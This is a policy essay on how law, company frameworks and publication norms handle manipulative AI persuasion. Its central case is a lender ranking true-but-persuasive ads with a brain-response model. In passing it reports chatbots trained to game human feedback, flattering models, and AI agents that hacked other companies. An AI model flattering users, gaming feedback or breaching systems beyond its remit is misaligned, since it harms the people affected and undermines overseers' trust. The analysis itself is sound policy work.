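Fraud is illegal however the fraudster chose the wording. Cases in which nobody lies are harder for the law. Suppose a lender is advertising short-term loans at high interest. It runs a thousand versions of a video through a model trained on volunteers' brain scans, and broadcasts the one with the strongest predicted response. Everything in the video is true. The volunteers agreed to take part in research, but the people who see the advertisement have never been in a scanner. Assume also that the method works, and more people apply for loans as a result. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that, but the rules should be able to handle a method that works.

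### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI. In the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which don't bind the courts, the main ban has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
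2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. People's ability to make an informed decision must be appreciably worse, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The lender meets the first condition, because the ban applies to users of a system as well as to its sellers. Whether it meets the second is much less certain. Subliminal techniques include flashing images too quickly for people to notice and drawing their attention to one thing so that they miss another. The winning video might qualify if it scored well because it distracts viewers from the interest rate. The Commission also warns about neurotechnology, but its example is a game that uses a headset to secretly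 extract private information from the player's brain activity, whereas the lender hasn't read any viewer's brain activity.

Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological vulnerabilities. One of the Commission's examples is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to an individual's personal data, whereas the lender shows everyone the same video. The lender may not know why that version scored best. It could have played on a fear or just been easier to follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, so ignorance isn't a complete defence. The Commission specifically includes systems that learn to game human feedback, like the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users. But it excludes incidental manipulation if the developer took suitable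 precautions.

It is also unclear whether a model that only ranks videos made by people "deploys" anything, because the model doesn't show the videos to anyone. A court could treat the ranking and the broadcast as a single use of AI, but most of the Commission's examples are chatbots and other systems that produce or deliver the content themselves.

True statements can count as deceptive. For the third condition, the Commission looks to EU consumer law, under which the Court of Justice has held that accurate information may mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. The fund manager who mentioned only the good years would probably break that rule. Consumer law may also be the more practical way to challenge the lender, because an authority needs to show only that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision, not that it causes significant harm.

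The AI Act's ban on manipulation doesn't cover minor influence. Suppose the chosen video raises the share of viewers who apply for a loan from 1.0% to 1.1%. In an audience of a million, 1,000 extra people apply, but nobody can tell them apart from the other 10,000 applicants, and most viewers behave no differently. An authority would struggle to show that the video had appreciably impaired anyone's judgement. The Commission does allow authorities to consider particular individuals when the manipulation is closely tailored to them, which would help a person targeted using a digital twin more than the audience of a broadcast.

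Whether the harm condition is met depends on what the lender is selling. Debts that borrowers can't repay could well be significant financial harm. But the Commission says that the effect on each person must be material, even though the number of people affected also counts. A soft-drink company that used the same model to make a million people spend €2 more each would gain €2 million and probably stay outside the ban. A changed vote is even harder to fit within the ban, because the main harms that the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and it mentions wider harm to society as something that may compound them. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* includes another example from the guidelines, in which subliminal techniques that encourage people to make healthy choices, such as giving up smoking, are unlikely to cause significant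 harm. The same technique can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose, which is reasonable if only outcomes matter but not if the objection is to bypassing people's judgement at all.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, it too requires distorted behaviour and a reasonable likelihood of significant harm. But it doesn't require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, so it would fit better if the lender aimed its video at people already in debt. It offers little protection against the shared-weakness route, because a bias that nearly everyone has is not due to age, disability or poverty.

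Breaking either ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so large. A company that sells brain-based scores could also argue that its product doesn't work, citing the studies in which TRIBE v2's predictions failed to track behaviour. But the ban covers techniques with the *objective* of distorting behaviour, whether or not they succeed, and the company's own advertising might be evidence of that objective. The authority would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

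### General-purpose models, labels and enforcement

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. One is harmful manipulation, which covers the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission again listed harmful manipulation among the systemic risks when enforcement began.

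TRIBE v2 only predicts brain activity, so it is unlikely to count as a general-purpose model. The language model that wrote the lender's thousand scripts might count. Its developer could test how well it persuades people in conversation, but that wouldn't show what happens when someone else uses a brain model to rank its scripts. The risk comes from combining the two systems, so neither developer can fully assess it by testing their own system alone.

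Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. McNeil reports that the AI Office in Brussels was hiring 38 more people, and that the Commission had set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The channel could matter a great deal here because few people besides employees would know how a company had chosen its messages.

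The AI Office's first serious use of these powers concerns hacking rather than manipulation. It began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it has exemptions for research and testing. The dispute could also affect brain models. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which would cover the use Meta intended for TRIBE v2 but not the lender's use of it.

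National authorities, not the Commission, enforce the bans in Article 5. In Denmark, the digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) handles manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, while the data protection authority handles some of the other bans, according to the digital agency's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The agency's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced the end of its first inspections. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to their national authority, but a viewer of the lender's video would have no grounds because the video doesn't show how the lender chose it.

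Labels don't solve this problem. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that since 2 December 2026, even older systems that generate content have had to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. Such a mark would show that AI had made the lender's video but not that another AI had selected it, and a video made by people needs no mark. On the same day, Article 5 gained a ban on AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. That ban will be far easier to enforce, because an investigator can look at the image and ask the person whether they consented, without having to work out what was going on in a viewer's mind.

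If a political party took the lender's place, it would also have to comply with the EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025. A party that uses personal data to target people online needs their explicit consent, given separately for political advertising, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as their political opinions or health. Political advertisements must also carry information about who paid for them. But the limits on targeting don't apply to a party that broadcasts the highest-scoring video to everyone. The regulation therefore restricts personalisation, which seems to make conversational AI only slightly more persuasive, and does much less to limit the choice of the most effective message for everyone.

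### Why neural-data laws may miss predicted responses

Several places have passed laws specifically to protect information about people's brains. When a model is built from brain scans, these laws protect the people who were scanned, but not others whom the model could be used to manipulate.

| Rule | What it protects | Does it protect the lender's audience? |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment, 2021 | Brain activity and information that comes from it | Probably not, because nobody recorded their brain activity |
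| Colorado's privacy law, amended in 2024 | Data from measuring a person's nervous system, when used to identify people | No |
| California's privacy law, amended in 2024 | Data from measuring a person's nervous system | No, because it leaves out anything inferred from non-neural information |
| UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology, 2025 | Neural data, and some other data used to infer mental states | Not directly, and it isn't binding |

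Such laws work well when a company holds recordings of someone's brain activity, as Chile's best-known case shows. Guido Girardi, a former senator, bought a headset that recorded his brain activity, and the company Emotiv kept the recordings. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete them. The lender's viewers couldn't ask for the same remedy, because no one recorded their brain activity.

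TRIBE v2 predicts how an average viewer will respond, so using it doesn't require measuring the actual viewers. Similarly, a clothing company could measure a few hundred volunteers and then make shirts that fit most strangers, and a law against measuring customers without permission wouldn't affect it. California's statute is especially clear on this point because it covers only information that comes from measuring a consumer's nervous system and is "not inferred from nonneural information". Nobody has measured the lender's viewers, and the model computes its prediction from the video, which is non-neural information.

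The volunteers' rights don't indirectly protect the audience either. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on scans of 25 people. If one volunteer withdrew and Meta retrained the model without that person's scans, it would probably make nearly the same predictions about everyone else. One person's refusal makes less difference when a model learns from more people. Volunteers could insist on consent forms that rule out advertising, but a form they sign with the laboratory doesn't necessarily bind a stranger who later downloads the model.

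The law applies differently when a model represents a particular person. Fine-tuning TRIBE v2 on an hour of someone's scans would use that person's neural data. A digital twin built from someone's posts and purchases would not, but general privacy law would still cover it. Europe's data protection regulation, the GDPR, covers inferences about an identifiable person, and California counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of a consumer. Someone who secretly built the kind of "shadow twin" that Bonagiri and colleagues describe would therefore have difficulty finding a lawful basis for it in Europe. General privacy law offers more protection against digital twins than the newer neural-data laws do, but the target has to find out that the twin exists.

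Lawmakers could close the gap by extending the definition of neural data to predicted responses. The argument for this is that a good enough prediction would give a persuader the same information as a recording, without the need for consent. But a prediction about the average viewer isn't about any particular person, so it is unclear who would have the right to see, correct or delete it. The definition might also cover a film editor's software or a psychologist's model of attention. UNESCO's recommendation to regulate products that may influence behaviour or foster addiction points to a better approach. A rule about how predictions are used can protect people even if nobody collected their data.

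### Company policies

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Most such measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. The frameworks typically set thresholds for a model's abilities, and the company promises to add safeguards when a model reaches one. The companies disagree about whether persuasion should be among the abilities covered.

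Google DeepMind's policy covers manipulation. King describes an "exploratory" threshold for models that could be misused to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct interactions with AI, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company distinguishes this from rational persuasion. It based its tests of Gemini 3 Pro on its manipulation experiments, and it plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents next. Because the threshold covers only direct interactions, it excludes the lender, whose viewers never talk to an AI, and TRIBE v2, which can't hold a conversation.

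OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The revised framework is for severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be sudden or impossible to remedy. Persuasion rarely meets either requirement. In the 2026 experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers, most of the AI's effect had gone when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, and a false belief can often be corrected.

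The other large developers have mostly left persuasion out of their thresholds. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice that July. Anthropic's thresholds have focused on weapons and on AI that can do AI research. Its usage policy does restrict some persuasion, and since September 2025 has prohibited the targeting of voters and deceptive interference in elections. A campaign that asked Claude to write different scripts for different groups of voters could break that policy even though no threshold applied.

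The case for OpenAI's approach is that a threshold suits abilities that suddenly make a catastrophe possible, and a model doesn't become dangerous when it moves opinions by 15 points instead of 14. The danger depends more on who uses the model, on whom and for how long, which a company can observe only after release. The case for DeepMind's approach is that a threshold forces a company to measure persuasion before release, when it can still change the model. This seems the stronger argument now that AI systems are more persuasive than professional canvassers in typed conversation. The measurement is useful even if nobody can say exactly where the threshold should be. King adds that DeepMind has released everything needed to run similar studies with human participants, so OpenAI's critics could measure persuasion without relying on OpenAI.

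Both approaches depend on the company's control over its own models. No one can enforce a usage policy on a persuader who runs an open model on their own computer, and no developer will notice what they ask it to write.

### Is the research itself a hazard?

If laws and company policies miss the lender, the remaining chance to intervene is earlier, when researchers decide what to publish. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which supplies the usual vocabulary, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds, including data hazards, which come from specific details such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to information already available.

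TRIBE v2's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the closest thing here to a data hazard, because without them an advertiser would need scanners, volunteers and a research team. Using a brain model to judge advertisements is an idea rather than data, and a marketing newsletter thought of it within two weeks, so keeping quiet about it would achieve nothing now. Warnings about manipulation could even be an attention hazard if they persuaded buyers that the tools work better than they do.

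Interpretability researchers have had a related argument about their own work. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered whether discoveries about how networks work might help companies build more powerful models faster than they help make models safe. They concluded that researchers should decide case by case, weighing how much a finding helps with safety against how easily someone could use it to increase models' abilities. They recommended publishing most low-risk work widely and sharing riskier findings with a few trusted people first.

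Later that year, Magdalena Wache pointed to a case in which the concern had come true. Anthropic's researchers had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. Another team used this finding to design a test for a different type of network, found that the network did badly, and changed its design to fix the weakness. It is unclear how much the finding sped up this work, since the team might have discovered the weakness another way.

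That debate was about more powerful models, but findings that bear on persuasion can be judged the same way, by whether they help manipulators more than they help people who want to detect or resist manipulation. Persona vectors help defenders more, because a developer can use them to catch flattery before a reply begins, whereas someone who wants a flattering chatbot can already ask for one in a prompt. A method for building accurate twins of people from leaked records would help manipulators more, because the people imitated gain little from it. Most research on brain prediction lies between these two, and so far it has given manipulators little that works.

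### What recent papers ask of their readers

Researchers who study persuasion often include a statement about misuse in their papers. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska advise developers against using their findings for harmful persuasion and call for work on detecting and preventing manipulation. They also make their code and data public, as is normal in their field.

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained models to imitate 244 psychological patterns, including obedience to authority, conformity and the urge to return a favour. They warn that a model which simulates these patterns faithfully may be better at social engineering, meaning tricking people into doing what an attacker wants. They advise against using their models for political messaging, automated negotiation or "customer manipulation", and say that responsible use requires continuous monitoring. But they release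 all of the data, code and weights, and because nobody can monitor a model that a stranger has downloaded, the advice will mainly influence people who already meant to behave well.

Other researchers discuss misuse more briefly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that language models might persuade people in harmful or covert ways, and they present simulated listeners partly as a tool for testing safety. Their work shows how hard it can be to separate harmful uses from beneficial ones. Besides training persuaders on simulated jurors, they fitted one of their equations to the verdicts from 446 historical sessions of the Old Bailey to estimate how each judge had weighed evidence. The stronger language models matched the real verdicts roughly 5% to 9% more often with these estimates added than when asked to play a judge. A law school could use the equations and code to prepare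 students for different judges, and a litigant could use the same equations and code to find out what a particular judge tends to overlook.

These statements are still useful because they put a foreseeable misuse on record, so a company that later ignores the warning can't easily claim it didn't know. This may matter legally under the AI Act, because the Commission asks whether a provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. But a statement can't replace a safeguard, and researchers rarely explain in them what evidence would have led them to hold something back.

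### A licence as a safeguard

Meta released TRIBE v2's weights and code under a Creative Commons licence that permits sharing and adaptation for non-commercial purposes. Meta's announcement describes the benefits for neuroscience and medicine but doesn't discuss misuse. Under the licence, Meta could object to the lender's use, which is plainly commercial. The licence doesn't seem to have deterred some sellers of advertising scores, though, and Meta would have to discover the lender's use and decide it was worth suing over.

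Even with perfect enforcement, the licence would be poorly suited to preventing harm, because it restricts commercial uses rather than harmful ones. A government that used TRIBE v2 to refine its propaganda could argue that it wasn't seeking profit. A start-up would need Meta's permission to use the model in a paid tool for detecting manipulative advertisements. The legal basis is also uncertain, because a Creative Commons licence restricts only uses that copyright covers, and courts have not settled how far copyright applies to a model's weights or the scores it produces.

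Some licences prohibit particular uses instead. Llama 3.2, which TRIBE v2 uses to process words, comes with a policy against fraud and disinformation. That policy fits the harm better, but it is just as hard to enforce against someone who runs the model privately. Free and open-source systems are exempt from much of the AI Act, but the Commission says the exemption doesn't cover prohibited practices. It also expects providers to exclude those practices in their terms of use and to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and a licence that only rules out commercial use does neither.

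### Open release or restricted access?

The choice is rarely between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A developer can publish a paper without the weights, or let approved researchers use a model on the developer's own computers, where it can log what they do. It can also release a model more widely once tests suggest that this is safe. Comparing the total benefits of research with the total risks is therefore misleading. Open release is the better choice if

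benefit (open) − benefit (restricted) > harm (open) − harm (restricted).

If nine-tenths of the scientific benefit would survive under restricted access, the extra harm has to be set against the remaining tenth.

The best argument for openness is that outsiders have found out how little these tools can do. Strawa's audit of TRIBE v2, Sahu and Pandey's test on replays and Rodrigues's forecasts of memory all used the model Meta released. If only Meta and a few paying customers had had access, the lender and a regulator would have had to take a salesperson's word for what an "engagement" score means. Restriction would also have left the full model with Meta, one of the world's largest sellers of advertising, so it would have done little to remove the risk of manipulation.

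Openness has benefits besides exposing failures. Clinicians can test ideas about neurological disorders before they scan patients, and a health agency with little money could look for a clearer way to tell smokers about help with quitting. People who build defenses against manipulation also need access. A browser extension that warns users about manipulative conversations has to run its own model, and its makers are more likely to have a small budget than a contract with a large developer.

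The best argument for restriction is that a developer who learns of a serious misuse after releasing a model can't recall the copies, whereas one who waits can still publish later. The evidence that TRIBE v2 is a poor guide to behaviour applies only to the present version. A successor that used more data, covered deeper brain regions and could be adjusted for individuals might do better, and people used to releasing such models might not check whether it did before releasing it. Restricted access also wouldn't have prevented all the outside tests, because someone can feed videos to a hosted model and analyse its predictions without having the weights, though a developer might be slow to approve a project designed to embarrass it.

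Several teams working separately make restraint harder. If five laboratories could each release a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It gives laboratories a reason to agree on a review before release instead of leaving the decision to the most optimistic one. But the argument works only if the model is dangerous, because otherwise the agreement lets the most nervous laboratory delay all the others.

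Bengio and colleagues describe the wider difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed. For persuasion, a developer could reduce the dilemma at modest cost. Before release, it could have the new model and an experienced strategist each choose messages on a harmless subject from the same set, then compare the messages' effects on a few thousand people. If the model does no better than the strategist, restricting it protects nobody, but if it does much better, the developer finds out while it can still act.

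A sensible policy would also depend on whom a model represents. For models of an average viewer, such as TRIBE v2, the evidence supports openness, because the gain to manipulators appears small and outside tests have been valuable. Access to models of identifiable people should be more restricted, because the person imitated bears the risk and researchers can answer most scientific questions without letting the public experiment on a copy of a named individual. Under the access rules that Park and colleagues planned for their interview-based twins, other researchers can see combined results on a fixed set of tasks but need approval to put new questions to an individual twin.
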